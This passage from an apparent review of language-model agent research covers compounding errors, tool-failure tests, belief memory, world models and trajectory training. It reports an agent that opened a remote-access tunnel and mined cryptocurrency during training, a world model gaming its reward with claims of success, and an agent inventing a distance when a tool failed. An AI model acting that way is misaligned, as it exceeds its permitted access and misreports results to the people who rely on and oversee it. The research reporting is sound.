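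Increasing model size fixed only the first problem. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. The horizon formula's assumption of constant accuracy is a good approximation in that condition, but it did not hold for the same models when the history contained errors.

Sinha and colleagues suspect that the cause is training to predict the most likely continuation of a text. A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose 99% of the people who write down running totals are careful and get 1% of them wrong, while the other 1% are careless and get half of them wrong. A good predictor assigns a probability of about 1.5% to a mistake in the first total. After one mistake, the probability that the writer is careless rises to 34%, and the probability of another mistake rises to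 17%. These estimates are right for somebody else's text, but they mislead a model that is supposed to produce correct totals, because one slip doesn't make the next sum any harder. The error resembles self-delusion in the box game, where a model treated its own choice as evidence about a hidden fact.

The effect disappeared when Sinha and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, so that the models wrote out their reasoning before each answer. These models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. One plausible explanation is that developers had trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers over likely continuations. Another is that the setup removed the reasoning of earlier turns from the context, and the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected didn't refer back to earlier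 answers. The training probably matters, because asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

Other remedies worked less well or suited fewer tasks. Telling Gemma3 models to recheck the previous total helped at first, but the checks filled the context and accuracy later collapsed. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked well because the running-sum task needs only the last total. A bug-fixing agent can't delete its history so freely, because the deleted turns may contain the only mention of the library version.

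Thinking also greatly increased the number of words a model could process in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These results are from 2025 and all of the models have since had successors, so the counts show how much thinking helped but not where the limit lies today. By the horizon formula, an 80% chance of completing 432 steps correctly requires about 99.95% accuracy per step, and 2,176 steps requires about 99.99%.

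Sinha and colleagues also looked for this pattern in tasks more realistic than adding up words. In failed attempts that other researchers had annotated, they searched for agents that repeated earlier mistakes or misjudged their progress because of them. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from planted errors. An agent may repeat a failed search because its earlier failures are in the context or because it has no better idea, and it's impossible to tell which from an annotated transcript.

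### When the tools change

In the running-sum task, the model gets no sign that it has made a mistake. An agent usually gets some sign from its environment, and the theory of recoverable mistakes assumes that the agent can use it. In a paper for the July 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do use such signs.

Lv and colleagues built a small simulated map service with twelve tools. One tool converts a place's name to coordinates, another converts coordinates to a phone number, others return ticket prices or distances, and a question can require up to six calls in a row. All names and phone numbers were made up, so a model couldn't answer from memory. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy to imitate 6,050 demonstrations in which every tool worked, and the other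 with GRPO, using a reward mainly for right answers. Before training, the model answered 29% of the 880 test questions correctly. Imitation raised this to 82% and GRPO to 91%.

Lv and colleagues then froze both agents and changed one thing at a time. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each agent lost. For changes that affected a single tool, the figure is an average over tests with different tools.

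| What changed | Loss after imitation | Loss after reward training |
|---|---|---|
| The request is indirect or vague | 4 | 17 |
| The request contains a lot of irrelevant text | 7 | 30 |
| A random code replaces a tool's name | 17 | 5 |
| A familiar tool name now has a different function | 32 | 23 |
| Tools convert in the opposite direction | 43 | 48 |
| Results arrive in a different format | 0 | 1 |
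| A tool returns nothing | 27 | 29 |
| A tool returns an error | 27 | 24 |
| A tool returns an error that names a replacement | 25 | 2 |
| A tool returns an error that gives a corrected value | 25 | 8 |
| The whole service becomes a medical one | 23 | 4 |

The rows about failing tools are the most informative. The imitation-trained agent lost about as much performance when the error message named the right tool as when there was no message, so it made almost no use of the message's content. The reward-trained agent also did badly when a tool returned nothing, and only slightly better with a bare error, but it recovered almost completely when the message named the right tool.

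Imitation seems to have removed an ability the model already had. Lv and colleagues scored how quickly each agent stopped repeating a failed call, with 1 meaning it stopped at once. When the error named a replacement, the untrained model scored between 0.72 and 1, depending on the tool. After imitation it scored between 0.12 and 0.32, and after reward training 0.99 or more. Every call in the demonstrations succeeded, so the agent trained on them could predict the next action without checking whether the last one had worked. The reward-trained agent had made failed calls of its own during training.

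In DAgger's analysis, the harm a mistake does depends on how easily an expert could repair it. One more call would have repaired these failures, so by that standard they were minor. The imitating agent still lost 25 points because it didn't make that call.

But the table doesn't show that reward training is better in general. The reward-trained agent lost four times as many points as the other when a request contained a lot of irrelevant text, and both agents lost about half their accuracy when the tools ran in the opposite direction. Lv and colleagues report that both often called the tools in the old order even though the new documentation described the change. Apparently they had learned the sequence of calls without learning the reasons for it.

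One altered observation can affect everything that follows, because it enters the history on which all later actions depend. In one transcript, a user asks for the distance between a pair of coordinates and a named place. The imitating agent tries to look up the place using a tool's old name and gets an error. It then calls the distance tool anyway, with a made-up second pair of coordinates. After that, the calls are valid and the numbers look plausible, but the answer could be right only by luck. Lv and colleagues show several such cases but did not measure how often or how far errors spread.

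Lv and colleagues made some questions impossible to answer, either by breaking a necessary tool that had no substitute or by deleting a fact from the request. The right response was to give up. When a tool broke, the imitating agent declined to answer in only 0.2% of cases. In its transcripts, it treats the error as if it were a result. The reward-trained agent often acknowledged the failure, but then sometimes invented an answer anyway. In one case it wrote that the distance tool was unavailable and that it would assume 10,000 metres. Every training question had an answer, so its reward had never depended on noticing when a question had none.

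Lv and colleagues also ran a rare test of whether training removes a weakness. They altered 30% of the demonstrations to include failures, redirections and renamed tools, along with suitable responses. After imitating this mixture, the agent recognised 99.6% of the impossible questions, and its performance fell much less than before on the hardest test of each other kind. Examples of redirection alone taught the agent to follow redirections but left its refusal rate at 1.7%, while examples of hopeless failures alone taught it to refuse but not to follow redirections. Since the altered demonstrations contained the same broad kinds of problem as the tests, the results don't show that an agent trained this way would cope with new kinds.

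The agents were small and the service was artificial. To check whether the artificial service affected the results, Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a real driving-distance service, retrained both agents and found the same patterns.

### Storing conclusions or probabilities

An agent that reads its observations correctly can still store a wrong conclusion. Suppose an online service times out three times because of a temporary limit on requests. Many memory systems would record that the service has failed. In later sessions the agent reads this note and avoids the service, so it never sees evidence that the note is wrong. Liao and colleagues call this a self-reinforcing error and designed Belief Memory to prevent it.

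Their system stores several candidate explanations, such as "the service is down" and "the service is limiting requests", each with a number for how well the evidence supports it. When a new observation supports a candidate, its number rises from $p$ to

$$p_{\text{new}}=1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),$$

up to a maximum of 0.99, where $\Delta$ is the strength of the new evidence. A candidate at 0.7 that gains evidence of strength 0.5 rises to 0.85. When the agent consults its memory, it sees the competing candidates together with their numbers.

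The numbers that Liao and colleagues call probabilities are not a belief state in the sense of the theory. A language model supplies $\Delta$ as its own uncalibrated estimate of confidence, and the numbers for rival explanations needn't add up to 1. An observation that supports a rival cuts a candidate's number to 0.25 whether the candidate had one piece of evidence behind it or twenty, although Bayes' rule would give very different results in those cases.

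The system still did well on ALFWorld, where Liao and colleagues compared it with six other memory systems and with no memory. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model chose the actions.

| Memory | Tasks completed, familiar rooms | Tasks completed, new rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 26.1% |
| ReadAgent, the best of the other six | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| Belief Memory, all stored experience | 63.6% | 53.8% |
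| Belief Memory, half of it | 58.6% | 61.2% |

With all of its stored experience, the system had a clear lead in familiar rooms but none in new ones. Liao and colleagues think a larger store ties the agent too closely to rooms it has seen. They also tested the system on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about conversations that span up to 35 sessions. Answers are scored by how much their wording overlaps with the correct answer. Using GPT-4o, the system scored 42.9, and the best competitor, Mem0, scored 39.7.

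It is harder to tell how much of this comes from storing probabilities. When Liao and colleagues replaced the probabilities with single conclusions, success on ALFWorld fell from 59.9% to 28.7%. But four of the ordinary memory systems also store single conclusions and did better than this version, so removing the probabilities must have damaged something else. In what is probably a fairer test, Liao and colleagues kept the probabilities in the system but hid them from the agent when it consulted the memory. Success then fell to 51.8%, slightly below ReadAgent.

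Liao and colleagues also planted false memories, much as Sinha and colleagues had planted false totals. The agent then received new observations, some of them unreliable. Belief Memory corrected nearly twice as many false entries as a memory that stored single conclusions. This fits the explanation of self-reinforcing errors, since an agent can return to an alternative much more easily if it has kept a record of it.

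### Calculating the belief outside the model

Belief Memory relies on a language model to weigh evidence. The Belief-State Engine, which Chattopadhayay and Halder described in September 2026, uses a separate program instead, the one that led GPT-4o to listen in the tiger problem. The program applies Bayes' rule after each observation and shows the model the resulting probabilities, but not the history behind them.

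The model listened about as often as it should in theory. Each episode began with one growl, so waiting for a lead of two would take about 1.7 more listens on average, and the model took 1.45. Chattopadhayay and Halder hadn't told the model at what probability to stop, so it apparently found a sensible threshold by itself.

As a check, they also broke the program so that it ignored the growls and always reported even odds. GPT-4o then kept listening until time ran out in 23 of 25 episodes, whereas without a reported probability it opened a door after a single growl. It could therefore choose to gather more information when the reported odds justified it. Its weakness in this game was in working out or using the probability, rather than a general reluctance to listen.

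The advantage was much less clear in a second task, a simulated security test of six machines, each either vulnerable or protected. The agent could scan a machine, with a 10% to 15% chance of a wrong result, or try to break in. Over 40 episodes, GPT-4o earned an average of −5.4 when given only the latest result, −2.8 when given exact probabilities and +7.9 when given its own written summary. The uncertainty in each average is too large to rank the three reliably. A list of probabilities for 64 possible states may also be harder to use than a list for two.

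A more basic limit is that the engine needs the exact probability of every observation in every state. The rules of the tiger game supply these probabilities, but a company's software does not. For the bug-fixing agent, somebody would first have to list the possible library versions and estimate how often each test passes under each one.

### The gap between belief and action

Better information helps a model only if it affects what the model does. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this link between information and action in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small maze. The prompt showed the whole maze at each step, so the experiment tests how the model uses information it has rather than how it handles missing facts.

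Okcu and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the model's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open, using the model's internal activations. They use "belief" to mean the probability distribution over states that these probes produce. An ideal observer of the maze would be certain of the state, so any uncertainty in this distribution comes from the model's internal representation or from the probes' failure to read it.

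They also estimated how much the model valued each state, by fitting a formula to the moves it chose. Let $\hat q$ be the decoded belief, $g$ the estimated value of a state and $T(s,a)$ the state that action $a$ leads to from $s$. The belief-action gap for a chosen action $a$ is

$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\left[g(T(s,a))\right].$$

The gap is the difference in value between the best action under the model's decoded belief and the action the model takes. If the best action has a value of 2 and the model picks one with a value of 1.5, the gap is 0.5.

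Over 3,194 decisions, Okcu and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first. The probes did not read the state any better after reasoning. On states they hadn't seen in training, they identified the exact position 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards. If these measurements are right, reasoning brought the model's actions closer to its beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

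However, the size of the improvement is doubtful. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the two gaps aren't on quite the same scale. Before reasoning, the fitted values predicted only 29% of the model's moves on new states, compared with 25% for a random guess among four directions. A gap based on such weak estimates could partly reflect errors in them.

Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model, asked directly, correctly answered that a wall blocked a certain direction and then moved in that direction. They also tracked which action the model favoured as its reasoning went on. Only 14 of 682 changes in the favoured action coincided with a change in whether one of its answers about the current state was correct, so most didn't come from correcting a mistake about where things were.

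The wording of the reasoning had a much stronger effect. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning and added a sentence asserting that its second-choice action was correct. The model switched every time when it had given its eventual choice a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was 95% or above. A neutral sentence changed the favoured action in only 9.6% of all cases. Thinking protected the Qwen3 models from wrong answers in earlier turns, but it gave gpt-oss-20b little protection from a wrong sentence in the reasoning it was still writing.

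## Training without task rewards: demonstrations and environment responses

The agent that had imitated only successful calls to the map service ignored error messages, and altering 30% of its demonstrations largely fixed this. What an agent learns therefore depends a good deal on what its training data contain. Developers need records of actions and the environment's responses, and they have to decide which parts the model should learn to predict. Neither requires scoring whether an agent finished its task.

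### What ordinary text leaves out

A finished program shows little of the work that produced it. The shop's code, for example, doesn't show which file the programmer opened first, which repair failed, or what the error message was. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding by Reconstruction* that models that write good short snippets struggle with large software projects because finished code omits these steps, and they tried to reconstruct them.

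Zeng and colleagues had a language model read about 300,000 code repositories from GitHub and write out how an agent might have built each one. In these scripts, a main agent plans the project and hands each file to a sub-agent, which reasons, reads other files and writes its own. To limit made-up content, they replaced the simulated results of file reads and the simulated code with the real file contents and code. In one version they also rewrote the reasoning step by step, keeping a new step only if it made the real code easier to predict. The average repository grew from about 4,900 tokens to 12,100.

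They then continued the pretraining of Llama-3-8B on 20 billion tokens, varying only 12% of the mixture. With raw code as that 12%, the model solved 34.8% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. It solved 36.6% with reconstructed trajectories and 37.2% with the rewritten reasoning, which is four more problems than with raw code. On APTBench, which tests separate skills that agents need, the average was 29.0 with raw code, 30.1 with reconstructed trajectories and 29.7 with the rewritten reasoning. The gains may be small because the simulated programmer ends up writing the correct code for every file. The data gain a plan and an order of work, but few real mistakes and no real error messages.

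Other developers collect trajectories by running agents. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes training ROME, an open agent model, partly on about 300 billion tokens of trajectories that stronger models generated in sandboxes such as file systems and simulated web shops. The developers kept failed attempts that those models later corrected, so that ROME would learn to recover from errors. An earlier stage used programmers' proposed code changes with the review comments and later revisions, which are among the few ordinary texts that record an attempt, a response to it and the next attempt.

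*IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on another open agent model, describes suitable trajectories as scarce and concentrated in a limited set of tasks. Its developers built more than a million containerised tasks from code repositories, ran an agent on each, and kept the trajectories that were valid and complete. Even a successful trajectory may be a bad example. ROME's developers found that a noticeable share of their expert demonstrations passed the tests despite containing logical errors.

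Running agents to produce data also carries a risk that collecting text doesn't, because the agents' actions have real effects. During ROME's reinforcement learning, a cloud firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The developers traced it to episodes in which the agent was running code. In one case, the agent had opened a remote-access tunnel to an outside address. They also found it using the servers' graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. Neither was part of any assigned task. In response, the developers built security hazards into some tasks and added trajectories in which an agent handled them safely to the later training data.

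### A common format for actions

Unlike text from very different sources, actions from different tasks don't share a vocabulary. Bending a robot's elbow, pressing a button in an Atari game and running `pytest` have nothing in common as raw data. Gato, the 2022 generalist model, converted everything into numbered tokens, including button presses and joint movements, which were divided into numbered bins. One network learned to predict the next token, whatever it represented. But a bin number has no meaning outside its own task, so knowledge of language helps little in choosing one.

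Today's software agents mostly use a simpler format, in which actions are text of a kind the model has already read, such as a shell command or a tool call that names a function and its arguments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report from the Qwen team, uses a single format of alternating actions and observations for seven kinds of environment: terminals, code repositories, search engines, tool servers, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. For the last three, the observation is a written description of the items on the screen instead of a picture.

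When environments share a common format, what a model learns about one can carry over to another. After the Qwen team trained a model to predict only terminal responses, its scores for predicting the responses of code tools rose from 52.0 to 63.5, and those for search engines rose from 20.2 to 32.0. However, the team's largest model led on the text environments but came fifth on the three with screens, which the team attributes to other models' training on images.

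Software now has something close to the unified interface that Liu, Lou and colleagues proposed in 2024. Robots fit less easily because a joint angle isn't naturally a word, and performance can depend on how developers divide movements into bins, as Cao and Xie's analysis showed. A common format also doesn't guarantee common meanings. Renaming a tool lowered the map-service agents' accuracy, though their calls were still text in the same format.

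### Which tokens should count

During training the model reads a whole trajectory, both the agent's text and the environment's responses, but the developer can choose which tokens it has to predict. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajLong*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_t m_t\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where the mask $m_t$ is 1 for a token that counts and 0 for one that the model only reads.

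The usual rule, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives in a guide to reinforcement learning, is to include the tokens the model chose in the loss and mask those the environment returned. This makes sense when training on rewards, because an update that made every token of a successful attempt more likely would credit the model for error logs it didn't write. That reason doesn't apply to plain prediction. An agent might well benefit from learning what `pytest` prints after a certain edit, which means learning $P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$, the environment's part of the trajectory.

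Zeng and colleagues masked the responses so that their model would learn how reasoning leads to actions instead of memorising tool output. Both of their reconstructed datasets used the mask, so their results don't show whether it helped. Peng and colleagues tested the effect of masking directly. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B on 40 billion tokens each, a quarter of them from agent trajectories, and then gave every copy the same fine-tuning on demonstrations.

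| Test | All tokens count | Only the agent's tokens count |
|---|---|---|
| Oolong-Synth (long texts) | 56.7 | 55.0 |
| GraphWalks (long texts) | 31.4 | 31.3 |
| CorpusQA (long texts) | 61.8 | 61.0 |
| FSC-V2 (search) | 40.9 | 42.2 |
| SkillsBench (tool use) | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 35.9 | 33.9 |

The unmasked copy, trained to predict every token, did better than the masked copy on six of the seven tests, mostly by small margins. It isn't clear that learning to predict the environment's responses caused the improvement. Both copies read the same number of tokens, but the masked copy was trained to predict fewer of them, and the unmasked copy also learned to predict instructions and users' requests.

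Peng and colleagues' own method turns trajectories into exercises. One kind replays an agent's edits to a file, and the model must work out what the file contained at a certain moment or which edit removed a given line. When the question is about the file's contents, the text stops before the agent next reads the file, so the model can't copy the answer. This trains the model to track a state that the latest observation doesn't show. Training on a mixture of three kinds of exercise gave scores of 54.4 on SWE-bench Verified and 36.4 on SWE-bench Pro, less than a point above training on the raw trajectories with every token counted. The state-tracking exercises alone gave the best SkillsBench score of all the variants, 12.0.

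The choice of mask can also have effects that appear only after further training. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, fine-tuned models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 terminal trajectories in which responses made up about 45% of the tokens. They trained one copy of each model to predict only the actions and another to predict both the actions and the responses. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the two 4-billion-parameter copies scored almost the same, 4.5% and 4.4%. All copies then went through the same reinforcement learning, which did not train them to predict responses. Afterward, the 4-billion-parameter copy that had learned to predict responses scored 7.2%, and the other scored 5.6%.

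Results for the larger model were mixed. After reinforcement learning, the copy trained only on actions solved more tasks on a single attempt (12.3% against 11.0%), but the copy also trained on environment responses solved more tasks at least once in 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%). Zhang, Makhija and colleagues found that the second copy kept more variety in the arguments and file paths it tried. Making the first copy's choices more random did not close the gap.

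They also found that training only on actions made a model worse at predicting terminal output than it was before any agent training. Like the imitation-trained agent on the map service, the model probably lost an ability that its training didn't require. The size of the later benefit is less certain, because the reported margins of error reflect repeated attempts at the tasks rather than repeated training runs.

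*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann et al., 2026) instead adds response prediction during reinforcement learning. Often fewer than 15% of the 8-billion-parameter model's attempts succeeded, so it could learn little from the reward on most attempts. But failed attempts still contain real file listings, build errors and test results. ECHO trains the model to predict these responses by adding the prediction loss, with a weight of 0.05, to the usual loss on actions. Compared with the same training without the extra loss, this raised success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 2.7% to 5.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.2% to 10.8% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

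The benefit nearly vanished for a model that had already learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations, which improved only from 7.6% to 7.9%. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues found that ECHO did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning (9.6% against 12.3%) on their 8-billion-parameter model after it had been trained on demonstrated actions. Predicting responses may therefore help most when a model hasn't yet seen competent behaviour in the environment. It can also do harm if it is weighted too heavily. Shrivastava and colleagues found that at four times the chosen weight, some runs collapsed into commands that were no longer useful but had easily predicted output.

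### Learning to be the environment

The Qwen team trained a text-based world model, also called Qwen-AgentWorld, mainly to predict what the environment would return, given the history and the agent's latest action. They trained it on more than 10 million trajectories from the seven kinds of environment.

The training had three stages. The first was next-token prediction on the responses. Many responses hold little information, so the team masked most of those that only repeated the request. For example, only 5% of the tokens from a tool that echoes its input counted in training. In the second stage, the model learned to reason before predicting, using about 7,000 selected examples. The third stage used reinforcement learning, and another language model scored most predictions by comparing them with the real responses. The reward depended on how well the model predicted the response, not on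 whether the agent completed its task.

A model can also exploit a reward for prediction. In this case, the model learned to add phrases stating that an operation had succeeded and that every field was correct, which raised its score without improving its predictions. In response, the team added rule-based checks and gave the judge stricter instructions.

On the team's own benchmark of 2,170 predictions, the smaller version's score rose from 47.7 to 56.4 out of 100 and the larger version's from 54.7 to 58.7. Both did best on the form of a response and worst on its facts. Search was the hardest environment for every model tested, presumably because nobody can infer the web's current contents from a query alone.

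More surprisingly, training a model to predict environment responses also made it better at acting. The team took a model that could already work as an agent and gave it only the reinforcement learning stage, in which it predicted one response at a time and called no tools. When tested as an agent with no further training, it improved from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 64.5% to 67.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 42.2% to 47.4% on SWE-bench Pro. Its score on WideSearch, which asks for tables of facts from the web, rose from 33.4 to 46.2. It also gained about 9 to 11 points on three benchmarks of a kind its prediction training had not covered.

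One pair of transcripts shows how prediction could help. The model has to set up a mailing list, but the mail server keeps rejecting the list's address as unknown. Before the training, the model predicts that a new routing rule will be enough, and it tries one variation after another until time runs out. After the training, it predicts that the server checks whether a recipient exists before applying any routing rule. The model then adds the address to the table of valid recipients, and the tests pass.

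When the model explicitly predicted in its reasoning what would happen next, it was right 69.9% of the time before the training and 78.3% afterwards. The Qwen team regards this as direct evidence that better prediction caused the gains, but they compared the model only with itself before the extra training, which may also have improved its general reasoning. The theorem that general agents contain world models doesn't settle this either. It shows that a competent agent knows how its environment works, but an agent with that knowledge could still choose badly.

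A world model can also replace the environment while a separate agent practises, although the agent then trains on task rewards again. The Qwen team used its world model to simulate a search engine for invented worlds, so the agent couldn't know any answers beforehand. An agent trained this way scored 50.3 on WideSearch, up from 34.0, while one trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 over the same early period. The team instructed the simulator to leave full answers out of its search results, and the agent learned to open more pages. On Tool Decathlon, a test of multi-step work with software tools, practice in a simulator without special instructions slightly lowered the score, from 32.4 to 31.5. Practice in a simulator told to inject errors and incomplete results raised it to 36.1. Much of the benefit seems to come from choosing the difficulties the agent faces, more than from saving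 the cost of a real environment.

### Trying something else where the expert was

Recordings of an expert don't show what would have happened if the expert had acted differently. In the method described in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025), the agent proposes several alternatives to the expert's action at each state in the demonstrations. The environment carries them out, and the results become training data. For instance, where the programmer opened the file that totals the basket, the agent might run the tests or edit a different file.

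Nobody has to score the results, and no expert has to comment on them, as DAgger would require. Zhang, Chen and colleagues use the results in two ways. In the first, implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict the next state from the current state and the action, by minimising

$$-\sum\log p_\theta(s_i^{\,j}\mid s_i,a_i^{\,j}),$$

where $a_i^{\,j}$ is the $j$-th alternative the agent tried in state $s_i$ and $s_i^{\,j}$ is what followed. The same network then learns to imitate the expert.

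In the second method, self-reflection, the model sees what followed the expert's action and what followed an alternative, then writes an explanation of why the expert's choice was better. In a simulated shop with a budget of 20 dollars, it might explain that a red shirt matches the requested colour but costs 30 dollars, while the expert's blue one costs 15. It then learns to produce the explanation and the expert's action from the original state, while also training on the ordinary demonstrations.

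Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in eight environments. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, completed, except for SearchQA, where the score measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the right one.

| Environment | Imitation only | World modelling first | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
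| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (calling functions) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (tool use) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (questions using search) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods beat imitation for every model in every environment, by 0.6 to 18.4 points. Self-reflection helped most with travel planning, where an itinerary has to satisfy several constraints. World modelling did well where actions have regular effects, as in WebShop, where it needed only an eighth of the demonstrations to beat imitation of the full set. It also raised the same model's success rate in unfamiliar versions of ALFWorld from 63.3% to 78.1%.

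A comparison with ungrounded explanations suggests that observed outcomes matter for self-reflection. When the model explained the expert's actions without seeing alternatives or their results, and then trained on those explanations, its success on WebShop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suspect that the explanations contained invented facts. However, the model saw neither the alternatives nor their outcomes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the outcomes.

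The results for world modelling are harder to interpret. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues also tried training first on environment responses and then on actions, using only their teacher's trajectories, and found no clear advantage after reinforcement learning. Perhaps world modelling helps more when the data include the agent's own alternative actions, because these show the results of actions an expert wouldn't take. They are also closer to interventions, since the agent chooses them without an expert's hidden knowledge. But the two experiments used different environments and models, so this is only a guess.

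The method addresses only part of the distribution shift in imitation learning. Every alternative action starts from a state the expert reached, so the agent learns what one wrong step leads to but gets no example of how to continue from there. Developers also need an environment they can repeatedly reset to the same state, which is possible with a container but not with a company's live price records.

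### Is it really the prediction?

*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a placebo-like control to test whether prediction itself explains why an agent acts better after learning to predict its environment. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to read a situation and an action, reason about them, and predict the next observation. In the main condition, the reward was the similarity between the prediction and the true next observation.

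In a second condition, the target was a real observation from another step in the data, so it resembled environment output but was unrelated to the action. In a third, a coin flip decided the reward regardless of what the model wrote. All three conditions used the same prompts, optimiser and number of training steps, and the untrained model served as the fourth. Che and colleagues then gave each version 64 attempts at every task in ALFWorld.

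| Training | One attempt, actions listed | At least once in 64, actions listed | One attempt, no list | At least once in 64, no list | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 45.8% |
| True next observations | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% | 52.9% | 57.0% |
| Mismatched observations | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% | 70.8% | 27.3% |
| Random rewards | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 74.1% | 52.8% |

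The first two columns of results come from tests in which the prompt listed every action the environment would accept. With a single attempt, the model trained on true observations gained 26 points. The model trained on mismatched targets gained 89% as much, even though it had become much worse at predicting what would happen. Training with random rewards led to 73% of the gain. Correct targets therefore added about 3 points over mismatched ones and 7 over random rewards, but this advantage disappeared when the agents had many attempts.

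Without the list, the agent had to compose each action itself. The model trained on true observations did worst of the three, although knowledge of the environment might be expected to matter more here. The environment failed to execute 65% of that model's actions, against 50% for the model with mismatched targets. Che and colleagues point out that predicting an action's effect differs from producing an action that the environment accepts.

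All the trained versions mentioned more of the objects around them, considered more alternatives before acting, and repeated cycles of actions less often. With the list of actions, the untrained model spent 25% of its steps repeating a cycle, while the model trained with random rewards spent only 2%. Failed actions fell from 63% of steps to between 14% and 20%. Much of the improvement may simply come from the model learning to waste fewer turns. It is much less clear how random rewards could teach this, since they should push the model in no consistent direction. The effect presumably comes from some feature of the training procedure that strengthens habits the model already has.

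The same pattern appeared elsewhere. In ScienceWorld, training on true targets led to 72% correct predictions and training on mismatched ones to 10%, but single-attempt success was 1.7% and 1.1% respectively, too low for a useful comparison. Che and colleagues also tried self-distillation on ALFWorld, in which the model learns from the word-by-word probabilities it produces after seeing the next observation. With the list, success was 29.3% for true observations and 26.7% for mismatched ones. On VisualWebArena, where agents see screenshots of websites, they trained a related 7-billion-parameter model with random rewards only. The share of tasks it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 34.8% to 39.8%.

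These results show that a gain in performance isn't enough to conclude that better prediction caused it. Comparing an agent before and after such training can't separate the effect of what the model learned about its environment from the training's other effects. *Qwen-AgentWorld* uses this kind of comparison to report its gains in acting.

They don't show that those gains have the same cause as the ones in ALFWorld. The untrained model in the audit wasted most of its steps, so it could improve a lot without learning anything about kitchens. A model that already repairs 64% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified has far less to gain from wasting fewer steps. Both models in the audit had 7 billion parameters, and neither training method was the ordinary next-token prediction of responses that Zhang, Chen and colleagues use. Some evidence points the other way. Che and colleagues cite work by Gupta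 and colleagues on Rubik's cubes, in which models that represented the cube's state more accurately gained more from later reinforcement learning.

The world-modelling results in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* are also harder to attribute to learning how to phrase an action, because the comparison agents had already learned that from demonstrations. Qwen2.5-7B completed 78.1% of ALFWorld tasks after imitation alone and 82.8% when world modelling came first. Training a version on shuffled next states would show how much of that 4.7-point gain depends on correct predictions. The demonstrations made a much larger difference, as the same model never exceeded 37.3% on a single attempt without them in the audit.

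## Training with task rewards: credit for late outcomes

A model trained to predict recordings gets a target at every token included in the loss. Task rewards provide much less information. The bug-fixing agent may work for 64 turns and then learn only whether the hidden tests passed, which is at most one bit. If it passes 1% of the time, the average result carries about 0.08 bits, because failure is the expected result. However, the reward measures what the developer wants, and it applies to the agent's own attempts, including its mistakes. The difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions caused the late outcome.

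### One score for the whole attempt

To raise the expected reward, training moves $\theta$ along the gradient of that reward. The environment's factors in an attempt's probability don't depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient, and nobody has to know how the container works. What remains is the policy gradient, which Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give in essentially this form:

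$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\right].$$

The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the action was than what the policy would do on average from the same point. Behaviour cloning follows the same formula, except that the actions are the expert's and every weight is 1. A developer who trains on rewards needs a way to calculate the weights.

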